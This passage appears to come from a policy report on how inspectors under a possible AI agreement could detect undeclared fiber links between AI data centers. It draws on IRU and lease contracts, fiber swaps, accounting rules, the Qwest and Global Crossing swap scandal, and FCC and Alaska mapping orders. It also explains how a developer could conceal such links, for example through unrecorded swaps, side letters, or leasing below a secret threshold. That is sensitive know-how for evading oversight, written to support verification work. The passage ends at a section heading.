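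Bankruptcy can also lead to disclosure, and it affects IRUs more than leases. A bankrupt carrier has already received the whole fee for an IRU, so it or its successor has a reason to cancel the contract and resell the strands. The National Law Review guide notes that the carrier would rather keep leases, because they bring in money every month. IRU holders are therefore more likely to have to defend their contracts in court.

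In the 2006 case *WorldCom v. PPL Prism*, a New York bankruptcy court ruled that WorldCom's IRU was a property interest and would survive the disposal of the cable. The opinion, which Lide quotes at length, reproduces parts of WorldCom's contract with a company called Cambrian. The contract gave WorldCom exclusive use of identified strands, described it as the "absolute owner", and let it buy legal title after 20 years for ten dollars. An inspector could learn both companies' names and these terms from the opinion, but the passages Lide quotes don't give the route.

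Because an IRU can be property, it may also appear in land records. The GTE contract treats the grant as an interest in real property and requires Qwest to sign and record any document that GTE reasonably considers necessary to protect its rights. It is unclear whether GTE ever asked for one. Searching the land records of the counties between two AI sites would cost little, and a recorded document would name the tenant. A tenant that wanted secrecy wouldn't record anything, but it would have less protection if the owner went bankrupt.

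Merger reviews can also reveal routes. In 2017 the US Justice Department allowed CenturyLink to buy Level 3 under a consent decree that required the companies to give up some dark fiber and named the city pairs involved. Such disclosures cover routes where the merging companies would otherwise have had too much control, so they may omit the busiest corridors, which have many competitors.

### What company accounts show

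Under current accounting rules, a listed American company that leases specific fiber strands for more than a year records the right to use them as an asset and the payments it still owes as a liability. The notes to its accounts give totals, such as the payments due in each future year and the average remaining term, but not routes, and they combine fiber with offices, warehouses and other leased property. The National Law Review guide's rule that an IRU is an asset and a lease is an expense is out of date for most leases, since both now belong on the balance sheet. The international standard, IFRS 16, includes a dark fiber example in which a customer with three specified strands in a cable between Hong Kong and Tokyo has a lease, but one that buys a share of the cable's capacity does not. A contract may also fall outside the rules if the owner can freely substitute other strands and would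 profit from doing so. An inspector could therefore learn from the accounts that a developer's total lease commitments had jumped, but could not identify a single fiber lease within the total.

### What companies have disclosed about recent AI deals

The largest fiber deals for AI become public through press releases, and the companies choose what to put in them. Zayo has released information about its long-haul expansion in stages. When it announced the 8,000-mile build on April 16, 2026, it said that a contract with an anchor customer supported the work, but it described the customer only as "a leading global AI infrastructure partner". An anchor customer, or anchor tenant, is the first large user of a new route, from which the owner expects to recover most of the construction cost.

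The same release lists the six new routes: Las Vegas to Reno, Denver to Chicago, Dallas to Austin, Columbus to Indianapolis, Atlanta to Ashburn, and Kansas City to Omaha. It also names nine corridors, such as Cleveland to New York, that get additional fiber along existing routes. Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* quoted a Zayo executive, Bill Long, who called it "a monster deal" but couldn't yet name the customer. Zayo already counted all the major cloud companies and big AI laboratories among its customers, so outsiders could only guess who the customer was.

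On August 6, 16 weeks later, Zayo announced that it was working with Nvidia on more than 8,000 miles of long-haul fiber. The release mentions six new routes and additional fiber in ten existing markets, but it does not list the routes or mention the April contract. The matching mileage and number of new routes suggested that Nvidia was the anchor customer, though the count of existing markets had risen from nine to ten, which left some doubt.

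That doubt is now small. Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer* reports that Zayo confirmed on the day of the August announcement that Nvidia was the anchor tenant from April. Zayo did not make the connection in either of its own releases, so an inspector relying on them alone would have had to infer it.

*Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, September 2026) reported a plan for 15,000 new route miles by 2030, including more than 8,000 with Nvidia. Some of these miles may not be on new routes, because Zayo's April figures for both totals included extra fiber along existing routes.

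Unlike Zayo's April announcement, Verizon's July 2026 deal with Google has a public customer and approximate value, more than $1 billion. Lightpath has an award from an anchor customer it has not named. Lumen, which Casper describes as Zayo's closest rival in scale, named Microsoft as a customer in 2024 and reported about $8.5 billion of AI-related contracts that year, but only as a combined total. Casper wrote in August 2026 that Lumen was still winning large AI-related contracts. That month, Blackman (2026), in *Lumen ready for AI traffic rush*, described Lumen's plan to pair its fiber with programmable networking that connects clouds, data centers and AI sites.

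The table shows what each company has disclosed. A dash means that there is no known disclosure.

| Deal | Customer | Route | Customer's strands | End sites | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zayo, April 16, 2026 | Unnamed | 15 corridors, 8,000 miles | — | — | — |
| Zayo, August 6, 2026 | Nvidia | Six new routes and ten existing markets, more than 8,000 miles | — | — | — |
| Verizon, July 2026 | Google | — | — | — | More than $1 billion |
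| Lightpath, 2026 | Unnamed | Columbus to Chicago, 392 miles | — | — | — |
| Lumen, from 2024 | Microsoft and others | — | — | — | About $8.5 billion in total for 2024 |

No company in the table has published its customer's strand count or the buildings the strands will connect, so the two columns an inspector needs most are empty. Zayo's April release gives the project's total fiber miles, but that total includes strands Zayo intends to sell to others.

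Secrecy about customers isn't new or specific to AI. In 2018 Zayo announced a route of about 600 miles from Reno, Nevada, to Umatilla, Oregon, and then a second anchor customer for it, without naming either customer. Telecom Ramblings' *Zayo Adds New Webscale for Reno Route, Plus a Datacenter in France* (2018) guessed that Facebook was one of them because of the route's connection with Prineville, Oregon. Such guesses are a reasonable way to decide which company to question, but they depend on knowing who has a site nearby, and a hidden tenant might have put another company's name on the contract.

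Casper reports that Nvidia is a customer with "significant access to capacity" on the routes and has no ownership stake. The phrase could mean dark strands or service on strands that Zayo lights, and Zayo has not published the form of the contract. Nvidia might use the capacity itself or make it available to companies that run AI sites, since its main business is selling them chips. An inspector with two declared sites on the Columbus to Indianapolis corridor would still have to ask Zayo which strands Nvidia holds there and whether they enter either site, and ask Nvidia who is using them.

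## Fiber swaps between carriers and the traces they leave

When carriers swap strands instead of leasing or selling them, an inspector may find no rent or purchase price to follow.

Suppose the first carrier on the invented 60-mile highway wants to sell service in a city 80 miles beyond the second town, and a regional carrier with a cable on that stretch wants to reach the first town. The first carrier trades 24 dark strands along the highway for 18 strands on the 80-mile stretch, so each side provides 1,440 strand miles (24 × 60 and 18 × 80). Both can now sell service along all 140 miles without digging a trench. If they had leased the strands to each other at Vermont's rate of $14 per strand mile, each would have owed the other about $20,000 a month.

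A swap can make sense even when both carriers already serve the same two cities and would seem, on paper, to be trading the same thing. Patrick Joggerst, who had run sales to other carriers at the cable company Global Crossing, gave New York to London as an example in hearings published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002). Wholesale customers want physically separate routes, so a carrier with one cable across the Atlantic might acquire capacity on another company's cable.

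A technology company that owns fiber could also make a swap. A developer with spare strands in one region could trade them to a carrier for ten pairs between its two 90,000-chip sites, without paying rent.

### What one swap contract contains

*SWAP IRU* (1999), labeled "Salt Lake City", is a contract between the American carriers Electric Lightwave and IXC that became public as an exhibit to a securities filing. Electric Lightwave gave IXC strands from Seattle to Portland, Portland to San Francisco, and Seattle to Spokane. IXC gave Electric Lightwave strands from Salt Lake City to Denver and from Denver to Dallas. Each company got an indefeasible right of use (IRU) in the other's strands, without legal title to them. The rights last until 20 years after the last segment on either side was complete.

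In their fiber swap, IXC and Electric Lightwave each maintain their own cable in exchange for the other's maintenance. Each also pays the other a yearly fee for every fiber mile it receives. The public copy of the agreement omits the fees, strand counts and route lengths, so an outsider can't tell whether the two payments roughly cancel. IXC also agreed to sell Electric Lightwave lit capacity between Phoenix and Dallas until at most six months after both networks were complete.

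IXC was still negotiating over part of its route with a third party that the public copy of the contract doesn't name, and the swap would lapse if the two had not signed by March 31, 1999. Some of the strands Electric Lightwave received may therefore have depended on that company. Under the contract, Electric Lightwave could use its strands for any lawful purpose and lease them to others. An inspector who found this document would learn five pairs of cities and the names of two tenants, but might still miss a company that IXC relied on for its route or one that leased strands from Electric Lightwave.

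### How the accounts treated a swap in 2002

Accountants have to decide what value, if any, to put on a swap. Morrissey (2002), then deputy chief accountant at the SEC, explained the American rules of the time to a House subcommittee in *Testimony Concerning Telecommunications Accounting Issues*. His testimony sets out three questions for a carrier to answer.

1. **Is the IRU a lease or a service?** It is a lease if the customer gets the right to specific assets, such as a particular fiber or a particular wavelength of light within one. If the carrier only promises an amount of capacity, it is selling a service and records the revenue gradually, as it provides the service.
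2. **If it is a lease, has the carrier in effect sold the asset?** If so, the carrier records the full value as revenue at the start. Otherwise, it records rent over the term. Guidance that took effect after June 30, 1999 generally treated fiber as real estate, which meant that a carrier could record a sale only if legal title passed to the customer. Many sellers concluded that their IRUs failed this test.
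3. **If the customer pays in fiber, does the exchange count at fair value or book value?** Fair value is roughly what the asset would sell for. Book value is what remains of its cost in the carrier's accounts after depreciation.

Whether carriers recorded a swap at fair value or book value made a big difference to their reported revenue and profit. Suppose two carriers swap strands, and each carrier's strands have a book value of $1 million and a fair value of $3 million. At fair value, each records $3 million of revenue and $1 million of cost, for a profit of $2 million, and a new asset worth $3 million. At book value, each replaces one $1 million asset with another and records no revenue or profit.

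Exchanges were generally recorded at fair value, but Morrissey explained that a swap of network capacity qualified for this treatment only if it met three conditions. The carrier could not intend to sell the capacity it received in the same line of business as the capacity it gave up. The capacity it received had to be a productive asset dissimilar to the one it gave up. The fair values also had to be determinable within reasonable limits. Most trades of strands for similar strands would presumably have failed these conditions, so the carriers would have had to use book value.

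Some carriers also sent each other checks. If two carriers pay each other $3 million on the day of the swap, neither gains cash, but each can claim a sale and a separate purchase. Morrissey testified that if the exchange of checks had no economic substance, the carriers should account for the deal as if the checks did not exist.

A company that made material fiber swaps had to describe them in the notes to its accounts, including how it valued them and any gain or loss. It also had to disclose noncash investments. If the swaps significantly affected its finances, it had to address them in management's discussion of its results. These rules did not require it to disclose the route or the strand count.

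### Today's rules and why a swap can leave little trace

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, dropped the test of similarity effective in 2005. Fair value is still the general rule, but a company now uses book value if it can't determine the fair value, if it is trading goods with another company in the same business to help supply customers, or if the exchange lacks "commercial substance". An exchange has commercial substance if the company expects it to significantly change the company's future cash flows. A swap that gives a carrier access to a new city probably meets this test, while a trade of two interchangeable routes may not.

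The lease accounting rules have changed for cable owners as well as for tenants. An IRU can now count as a sale even if title doesn't transfer, for example if it covers most of the fiber's remaining useful life. The accounting for a particular swap depends on the contract, because both the exchange rules and the lease rules may apply.

Whichever rules apply, an outsider may see very little of a swap in the company's accounts. If no money changes hands, the swap adds nothing to the cash the company reports paying or receiving. If it is recorded at book value, it doesn't change total assets either. A tenant that has paid in full with its own strands owes no future rent, so the swap doesn't add to the company's lease commitments, the one total in which an inspector might have noticed a large new lease. The right to use the strands is still an asset, but it is reported only as part of the company's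 total for leased property.

The notes to a large carrier's financial statements probably wouldn't disclose a swap of ten fiber pairs, because it would be as immaterial as a lease of the same size. Private companies usually don't publish accounts at all.

### Qwest and Global Crossing

Swaps became notorious because Qwest and Global Crossing used them to make their businesses look bigger. Both carriers faced a glut of fiber and falling prices in 2000 and 2001. Qwest had predicted double-digit growth, according to the SEC (2004). When its ordinary services grew too slowly to meet its forecasts, it began selling IRUs to fill the gap, and when demand for IRUs fell, it turned to swaps.

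Global Crossing had a further reason to make swaps. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Swaps Misled, Data Show* quotes a May 2001 email in which Global Crossing's chief financial officer warned that the company was close to breaching its agreements with its banks. About $6 billion in loans and other financing was affected. He wrote that securing swaps would have "a big effect" on keeping the loans in good standing.

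Qwest booked revenue from the swaps at the start of each contract, while Global Crossing generally spread it over the contract's life in its official accounts. Global Crossing also published a "cash revenue" figure that included almost the full value of its side of each swap. According to the subcommittee chairman's opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings, the swaps added $720 million to that figure in the first half of 2001.

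According to the same statement, Qwest sold more than $1 billion of network capacity in 2001, and swaps made up more than two thirds of those sales. Two days before the hearing in September 2002, Qwest announced that it would restate about $950 million of swap revenue. Other members of the subcommittee mentioned a total restatement of $1.4 billion, which presumably covered more than swaps.

The figures in the SEC's Qwest cases are much larger, but they aren't estimates of swaps, because the cases also covered equipment sales and other alleged misconduct. In October 2004, the SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently recognizing more than $3.8 billion of revenue, and Qwest agreed to pay a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 19136* (2005), on charges against the former chief executive and eight others, gives a figure of more than $3 billion.

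| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $720 million | Global Crossing's "cash revenue" from swaps, first half of 2001 |
| More than $1 billion | All Qwest's sales of network capacity in 2001, over two thirds of them swaps |
| About $950 million | Qwest's swap revenue from June 30, 2000 to the end of 2001 that it said it would restate |
| More than $3 billion | Revenue in the SEC's 2005 case against former Qwest staff, from swaps and other sources |
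| More than $3.8 billion | Revenue in the SEC's 2004 case against Qwest, from swaps and other sources |

Many of the swaps closed in the last days of a quarter. Roy Olofson, formerly Global Crossing's vice president of finance, testified that 13 of the company's 18 largest IRU deals in the second quarter of 2001 were last-minute swaps in which the two sides exchanged equal or nearly equal amounts of cash. At the end of the first quarter, Global Crossing had made a deal with the carrier 360networks. Olofson heard that Global Crossing was to pay $200 million and receive $150 million, but that only the $50 million difference changed hands. Global Crossing counted the $150 million as revenue. 360networks went bankrupt, and Global Crossing never got the capacity.

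Joggerst maintained that Global Crossing had real uses for what it bought, including capacity across the Atlantic, though he conceded that the deals closed early to meet revenue targets. But in March 2001, one of the company's engineers wrote that his team hadn't been able to justify buying $15 million of capacity from Qwest, and that the sales staff now wanted $60 million. Another employee complained of having to sell "the junk" left over from earlier swaps.

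### Promises left out of the contracts

Qwest could book its revenue at the start only if the buyer was getting a specific, fixed asset. Its customers wanted porting, which the SEC (2008), in an amended complaint, defines as letting IRU buyers exchange their fiber or capacity for something different at a later date. Porting made immediate revenue improper because the asset was no longer fixed. The SEC alleged that Qwest staff therefore promised the right to port in secret side agreements and hid them from the company's accountants and auditors.

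One of the deals, with the British company Cable & Wireless, was worth $109 million to Qwest at the end of 2000. A side letter allowed Cable & Wireless to exchange the capacity for faster connections, either on the listed routes or on others the companies agreed to before the end of 2001. Cable & Wireless wanted more assurance and received an email from the computer of Qwest's president that guaranteed the exchange. According to testimony in the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings, the president was out of the office that day and couldn't recall whether he had sent it. A Qwest negotiator who had forwarded the draft denied sending the final version.

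Global Crossing's contracts with Qwest mentioned porting, but both companies had to consent to each change. Global Crossing's lawyer, Jackie Armstrong, testified that Qwest had promised orally to consent. She had warned her company that it would probably lose if it went to court to enforce the promise. Qwest's negotiator denied guaranteeing consent, but said she had no reason to expect that Qwest would refuse.

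For an inspector, the most important evidence is an email that Armstrong sent to Qwest in December 2001. She complained that the deals included whatever capacity Qwest could switch on by the end of the quarter, rather than the capacity Global Crossing needed. Global Crossing had accepted it only because it expected to move to the right routes afterwards. Anyone who read only the contracts would have placed Global Crossing on routes it did not want and could not have learned which routes it wanted instead.

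A third customer, FLAG Telecom, had a similar understanding. Its sales director testified that the company bought capacity on one Pacific cable expecting to exchange it for a larger amount on another that wasn't yet in service.

The capacity in these examples was lit, and a carrier can often move lit capacity by changing its equipment settings. A tenant with dark strands is harder to move because technicians have to reconnect fibers at each end and perhaps at joints along the way. But the SEC's definition of porting includes dark fiber, and a side letter could in principle cover strands.

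### How the promises came to light

None of this came to light through the accounts. Olofson raised concerns with a superior in June 2001, after the chief executive told analysts that there had been no swaps in the first quarter. On August 6, he wrote to Global Crossing's chief ethics officer. In January 2002, the company announced that it had investigated his concerns and found no merit in them. According to Olofson, it had never interviewed him or shown the letter to its auditor, and it had already fired him.

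Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002. The House committee was already investigating accounting at Enron, and in March its staff began reviewing documents from Qwest. The staff collected emails and interviewed employees of both carriers and some of their customers. On the day of the hearing, a Cable & Wireless executive signed a sworn statement about Qwest's promises.

Qwest's finance department had known for almost a year. Its chief financial officer, Robin Szeliga, testified that her staff searched the contract records in the fall of 2001 and found three side agreements that worried her. Cable & Wireless had also sent Qwest a copy of the email from the president's computer. Szeliga discussed the Cable & Wireless deal with the auditor and the board's audit committee, and concluded that $109 million was too small a part of Qwest's revenue to require a correction. The $109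 million is more than 500 times the yearly rent for the developer's ten pairs in the invented case.

The people involved also avoided writing things down. An anonymous letter that reached a Qwest director in April 2002 claimed that they had done most things orally.

### Relying on contracts and accounts

The case shows that a genuine, signed contract can mislead an inspector in two ways. First, the buyer may never use the capacity. Olofson told the committee that, according to reports by Global Crossing's engineers, most of the IRUs the company had received in swaps were worthless. An IRU between two towns is therefore weak evidence of a working link until someone sees test results or equipment at both ends. Second, the buyer may be using a different route, under a promise recorded only in an email or not at all.

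An inspector with the power to demand documents should ask both companies for them. Qwest's copy of the contract did not show how firmly Qwest had committed itself, but Cable & Wireless had kept the email that did. Engineers are also likely to have written more candidly than sales or finance staff. Global Crossing's engineers objected in writing while the deals were still being negotiated, because they would have had to use the capacity.

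However, Qwest and Global Crossing wanted to report more revenue, not to hide a cable, so they had a reason to make the deals look large. They concealed only the terms that conflicted with their accounting. The case is therefore not evidence that carriers use swaps to conceal links between sites, or that doing so would be easy.

Investigators may not find out about a hidden link the same way, either. When Global Crossing collapsed, investors lost billions of dollars and thousands of employees lost their jobs, so there was strong pressure to investigate and many people were willing to talk. If a developer secretly traded strands for a link between two sites, nobody would lose money and only a few people might know. One of them could still come forward, as Olofson did, but his company ignored him until it was bankrupt.

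### Swaps on federally funded routes

One US grant program made it harder to swap fiber unnoticed. The Broadband Technology Opportunities Program (BTOP), which began in 2009, paid for new networks and restricted their owners from selling or leasing them. In 2011 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the program, granted a general waiver for certain indefeasible rights of use (IRUs). According to NTIA's *BTOP's Sale/Lease Restriction, Indefeasible Rights-of-Use, and Fiber Swaps* (2012), the waiver covered an IRU only if the buyer was a broadband provider, paid in money, and did not take most of the capacity on a route.

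The program allowed swaps case by case. A grant recipient that wanted to trade strands on a funded route had to notify NTIA in advance and request a waiver for that deal. The request had to describe the assets on both sides, how the recipient had valued them, and why the trade would benefit the government and the people the network was meant to serve. NTIA would then consider whether the assets on both sides were of adequate value.

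These requests should have left a government record of what company accounts tend to omit, but only for routes built with this program's money. If either end of a path between two AI sites runs through such a network, the inspector should ask NTIA whether the owner ever applied for a waiver. An AI agreement could include a similar rule requiring carriers to report any swap of strands on a route that passes a declared site.

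## How regulators have obtained confidential fiber maps

A regulator with legal power over carriers can order them to file maps they would never give a database seller. The Justice Department used some carriers' files in its 2005 merger reviews, though the public copies hide the carriers' names. Ten years later, the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, gathered route maps from carriers across the country and then had to decide who else could see them.

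### Why the FCC wanted the maps

The FCC was studying "special access", its name for dedicated lines between two points, such as a cell tower and the phone company's switch. It capped the prices that many established telephone companies charged for these lines, but relaxed the caps in a metropolitan area once enough competitors had put equipment in the established company's buildings. In August 2012, the FCC's *Special Access for Price Cap Local Exchange Carriers* found that this test measured competition poorly and suspended the rule for relaxing the caps. The FCC promised to collect better data, and ordered the collection that December.

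The FCC wanted the maps to show where competitors could offer service. A company with fiber down a street can easily connect more buildings on it, so the FCC needed to know which streets the fiber followed. Cable companies objected that they didn't keep such detailed maps and would have to visit sites to make them. Their trade associations offered whatever maps the companies had, or a rough outline of each network. The FCC's *Special Access for Price Cap Local Exchange Carriers* (2013) rejected the offer because FCC staff would have had to fill the gaps from other sources, including third-party data, and the result would have been less detailed, uniform and accurate. The FCC named no commercial database, but an inspector who relied on one would face the same problem.

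### Who had to file, and what

In areas with price caps, the duty to file applied to established telephone companies, their competitors, cable operators, wireless companies, electric utilities and local governments if they sold dedicated lines or had connections capable of carrying them. Small sellers were not exempt. Some large buyers also had to file, but the FCC's *Instructions for Data Collection for Special Access Proceeding* (2014) excluded customers whose only relevant activity was providing an information service, such as internet access. A technology company that rented lines and sold no network service might therefore have had nothing to file. A company with its own private fiber network was not automatically exempt, according to the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014).

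The table shows the main items that competitors of the established companies filed, and what the FCC later let outside reviewers see.

| Item | What the companies filed | What outside reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber routes | A map file, with the company's name and registration number on each line | The companies with fiber in each census block, or the distance from a connected building to fiber |
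| Connection points with other networks | Coordinates and the year of first use | No exact locations |
| Connected buildings | Address, supplier of any IRU, speeds sold and speeds used internally | The same, but with no exact speeds above 1 Gbit/s |
| Prices | Monthly bills for each circuit, with customers' names | The bills, with codes in place of names |

The maps had to be accurate enough to identify the street a cable ran along, but not its position within the street. Each company also had to explain how it made its map and assess its accuracy. Commercial sellers publish no comparable explanation or assessment for their individual routes.

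Companies didn't have to map long-haul links between their service territories, so the maps could have left out the 60 miles between the two towns on the invented highway. The maps covered fiber a company owned or held under an indefeasible right of use (IRU), which the FCC's *Mandatory Data Collection* (2014) defined as lasting at least ten years. A developer with a five-year lease would not have had to map its strands, though the cable's owner might have mapped the cable. The instructions also asked only for lengths of fiber with terminating equipment at both ends, which may have left out cables that were entirely dark.

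Cable operators got further concessions inside their own franchise areas, where they didn't have to map the final stretch to each customer and could leave out some connections that were not in service. Commissioner Ajit Pai objected that the original order covered every path capable of carrying a dedicated service, as Broadcasting & Cable's *Cable Get Some Concessions In Special Access Order* reported.

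### Enforcing the order

The FCC could fine a company up to $160,000 for each day it failed to file, with a maximum of $1,575,000 for a continuing violation, which the company would reach on the tenth day. That maximum might worry a small carrier, but it is about 0.03% of the $5.6 billion cost of the chips at the two invented sites, so it would not deter a developer with a violation to hide.

The FCC could also notice missing companies by checking responses against Form 477, on which internet providers already reported their broadband connections. Every company that had filed the form for connections to customers also had to answer the new collection, if only to certify that the questions didn't apply. Any of these companies that sent nothing probably had data to report. Inspectors could compare a carrier list with construction permits in the same way.

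The process took more than two years. The FCC adopted the order in December 2012, needed clearance from the White House budget office, and set the last deadline for February 27, 2015. Most of the data described 2013, so they were more than a year old when the FCC received them. An AI agreement that relied on a similar exercise would need regular updates to the data, because a developer could lease new strands after each collection.

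### Who could look at the filings

The FCC wanted outsiders to check its analysis, but it didn't want competitors to see each other's maps and prices. Only outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in a client's competitive decisions could see the most sensitive data, and they had to sign an undertaking to use it solely for the FCC proceeding.

Reviewers worked in a "secure data enclave", a protected computer system run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They could log in remotely or visit NORC's offices in Bethesda, Maryland. The system recorded what each person opened and blocked saving, printing, emailing and downloading. Reviewers who wanted to take out the results of an analysis had to ask NORC, which checked that the results didn't contain the underlying data.

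Fifty people applied for access to the FCC's confidential data in the summer of 2015. Eight parties objected, including a consulting firm acting for 126 clients. Service Electric, a cable company, argued that disclosing its routes and connection points could expose it to sabotage. Others feared that competitors would learn where to target their business. The FCC's *Order and Modified Data Collection Protective Order* (2015) rejected most of the objections as too late, because the companies had ignored earlier chances to comment, and found that the restrictions on access addressed their concerns.

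The FCC kept the route maps out of the enclave because other government agencies had raised concerns about critical infrastructure while the budget office was reviewing the collection. Instead, it gave reviewers lists of the companies with fiber in each census block, the smallest area the Census Bureau uses and often a single city block in urban areas. It promised to consider requests for other formats if they added no risk and offered valuable insights.

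The FCC also hid exact speeds above 1 Gbit/s because it worried about identifying places that buy a great deal of capacity, which are the places an inspector would be looking for. A building that used a 400 Gbit/s channel would therefore look the same as an office with a 2 Gbit/s line.

### AT&T's objection and the security argument

AT&T, an established telephone company that wanted less regulation, asked the FCC to release the route maps to the approved reviewers. It said the census-block data showed competitors' fiber almost everywhere that customers wanted dedicated lines. The competitors said they could compete only in buildings they already served, because their fiber was generally too far from other buildings. According to Fierce Network, AT&T argued that the detailed maps would let everyone test this claim, and that existing confidentiality rules were enough to protect the maps.

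The FCC gave two reasons for withholding the maps. It argued that publishing exact routes and connection points might help someone attack the network, and that reviewers didn't need them because no reasonable nationwide measure of competition could depend on finer detail than census blocks. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the FCC's position in 2013, when it demanded street-level maps because competition seemed to occur at a level "perhaps as low as the building/tower". If the FCC needed that detail to study competition, AT&T could fairly claim that the FCC's critics needed it too.

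In *Does the FCC Fear Evidence of Competition in Special Access?*, a Morning Consult opinion piece, the industry advocate Bruce Mehlman took AT&T's side but made a weaker argument. He wrote that the FCC should release the maps because aggregating the data would remove both the commercial and the security concerns. But the census-block table already aggregated the data in this way, and AT&T was complaining that it was too coarse.

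The stronger reply to the FCC is that controlled access works. The FCC put prices and building addresses in the enclave and told the smaller companies that the enclave's protections were sufficient. Treating routes differently makes sense only if a leaked map would do more harm than a leaked price list. That is plausible, because a carrier can change its prices in a day but can't easily move a buried cable.

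The argument would be much stronger against an international inspector. The FCC's reviewers were American lawyers and economists who risked sanctions if they broke the rules. An inspector might come from a rival government with an interest in knowing where to cut cables, and that government would be hard to punish for copying a map. Controlled access might therefore fail politically even if the computer system were secure.

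### Publishing the answer and keeping the map

By 2019, the FCC had decided that an established telephone company faced actual or potential competition around one of its wire centers, the buildings where its local lines meet, if another company had fiber within half a mile. The FCC could use the confidential maps to determine which wire centers met this test. Its *Wireline Competition Bureau Initiates Process to Publicly Release List* (2019) proposed to publish only a list of those wire centers, without naming the competitors or showing where their cables ran.

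The FCC admitted that a competitor might combine even this list with its own knowledge to work out the general location of some routes. Suppose two wire centers are three quarters of a mile apart and only one is on the list. Some other company's fiber must then come within half a mile of the listed one but stay more than half a mile from the other, which may leave only a few streets. The FCC gave carriers ten business days to object, and they had to explain what nonpublic information the list would reveal and how this would hurt them.

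An inspector could use the same method, asking whether any one tenant holds ten or more fiber pairs on a continuous path between two declared sites instead of requesting every route between them. The yes-or-no answer would not reveal which road the fiber follows or who the other tenants are. The inspector would have to limit such questions, because the answers to many of them, with slightly different places and numbers, could be used to reconstruct the map. The threshold would also have to stay secret, or a developer could avoid detection by leasing nine pairs.

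The method depends on trusting whoever calculates the answer. The FCC could do the calculation because it held all the carriers' filings and had no cable of its own to hide. In an agreement between rival states, each government would probably hold its own carriers' records and could give a false answer. As a compromise, inspectors could run the calculation on the original records in a secure room in the host country. The host could check that only the answer left the room, as NORC did with reviewers' results. The inspectors would still need a way to detect whether the host had removed records beforehand.

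### Accuracy in Alaska

The FCC's Alaska Plan provides $1.5 billion over ten years for phone and internet service in remote parts of the state. Carriers that take the money must file precise maps of their fiber and microwave links so the FCC can see where a weak link limits local service.

In 2017, the FCC required these maps to be accurate to 7.6 meters (about 25 feet), 95% of the time. The Census Bureau uses the same standard for its roads and boundaries, so the fiber would line up with the other data. *Connect America Fund* (FCC, 2020) gives an example of the errors the FCC wanted to avoid, in which a link appears to reach a cell tower but ends at a nearby hospital, and the FCC wrongly concludes that the tower has fiber. An inspector could make the same mistake with a cable that ends at an AI site's neighbor.

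GCI, a large Alaskan carrier, proposed an accuracy of 1,000 meters instead. The FCC refused, but allowed estimates within 50 meters for the first filing, in August 2018. The state's trade association then asked for a waiver for all buried and overhead fiber on land. It said carriers had no business reason to keep such exact records, and that where these records didn't exist for buried cable, someone would have to walk the route and trace the signal from above ground.

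Seven of the ten companies that reported owning fiber in March 2019 certified that all their links and connection points met the standard. But by March 2020, when the FCC rejected GCI's appeal, GCI had not supplied data that met the standard for any of its fiber links on land. The FCC said GCI could at least have located its overhead cables in towns and anything it had built since 2017.

GCI said it had already spent 2,000 staff hours and $265,000 on mapping and still had 2,500 miles of land-based fiber to survey. It never estimated the cost of finishing, which hurt its case. It also claimed to have more fiber than all the other participants combined. If so, the seven companies that complied owned less than half of the fiber in the plan, and inspectors who counted compliant carriers instead of miles would overestimate compliance.

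The case suggests that a legal order can't quickly produce records a carrier never made. Qwest's contract required it to give GTE detailed drawings of its new cable, but an older network may have no such drawings. An inspector should ask first for existing records and demand a new survey only for the few hundred meters around each declared site.

### Maps that governments restrict

Concern that fiber maps could help an attacker predates these FCC disputes. In July 2003, the Washington Post reported that Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had used public material to map the fiber networks serving American businesses. Richard Clarke, who had recently stepped down as White House cybersecurity adviser, suggested that Gorman should get his grade and then burn the dissertation.

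Gorman's sources were already public, so the supposed danger came from combining them. Database sellers also combine public sources, so secrecy mainly protects details their databases lack, such as exact positions, connection points and the names of important customers.

The European Union's Gigabit Infrastructure Act of 2024 lets a company that wants to build a network request the location, type and current use of existing ducts, poles and similar structures. Most of the act has applied since November 2025. The act doesn't count cables or dark fiber as physical infrastructure, and it allows limits on access for security and confidentiality. An inspector with this information would know where a duct runs, but not how many fiber strands it holds or who uses them.

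China's Surveying and Mapping Law is a greater obstacle to independent checks. Foreign organizations need government approval to survey in China, must work with a Chinese partner and may not handle state secrets. An inspector would probably need explicit permission in the AI agreement to trace a buried cable from a declared site.

### Strand counts and tenants

Regulators did not ask for the number of strands in each cable under any of these schemes. In the FCC's 2015 collection, each line on the map had only four fields: the company's name, its trade name, its registration number and a record number. The Alaska rules dealt with where the links ran.

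The FCC came closer to identifying tenants. Its billing data listed the customers of dedicated lines, and its building records included the main supplier of any IRU. But the bills covered dedicated services rather than particular dark strands, and the building records showed how a connection reached one address but not the address at the other end. Outside reviewers couldn't see the customers' names.

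An inspector with similar powers would have to ask for more than the FCC did:

- the strand count of every cable that enters a declared site or passes close to it, including cables that are entirely dark
- the holder of the right to each strand, whether by lease, IRU or swap, and anyone who has received the strand from that holder
- the buildings where each tenant's strands end
- long-haul stretches and private networks, both of which the FCC's rules could leave out
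- the method and date of each map.

The owner of a cable should have most of this in its records, though finding the final user might take a second request, to the tenant. An inspector checking one pair of sites might need records from only a dozen carriers. That would be much less work than the FCC's collection, which would have taken some 870,000 hours at the agency's estimates of 134 hours per response and about 6,500 respondents.

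## Checking two declared sites against the route data

An inspector can check two declared sites against the route data in seven steps: determine the sites' coordinates, select the routes near each site, trace every path between them, list owners and possible tenants, list innocent explanations, compare the result with the declarations, and decide what to ask the operator or the carrier. Tracing the paths takes the most work, and public sources provide the weakest information about tenants.

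Suppose the two sites of 90,000 chips are in Columbus, Ohio, and Chicago. The sites are hypothetical, but fiber does connect the two cities, and two carriers have announced new routes between them. The example relies on public announcements and city-level locations, so it leaves out where cables enter any building.

### The sites and the routes near them

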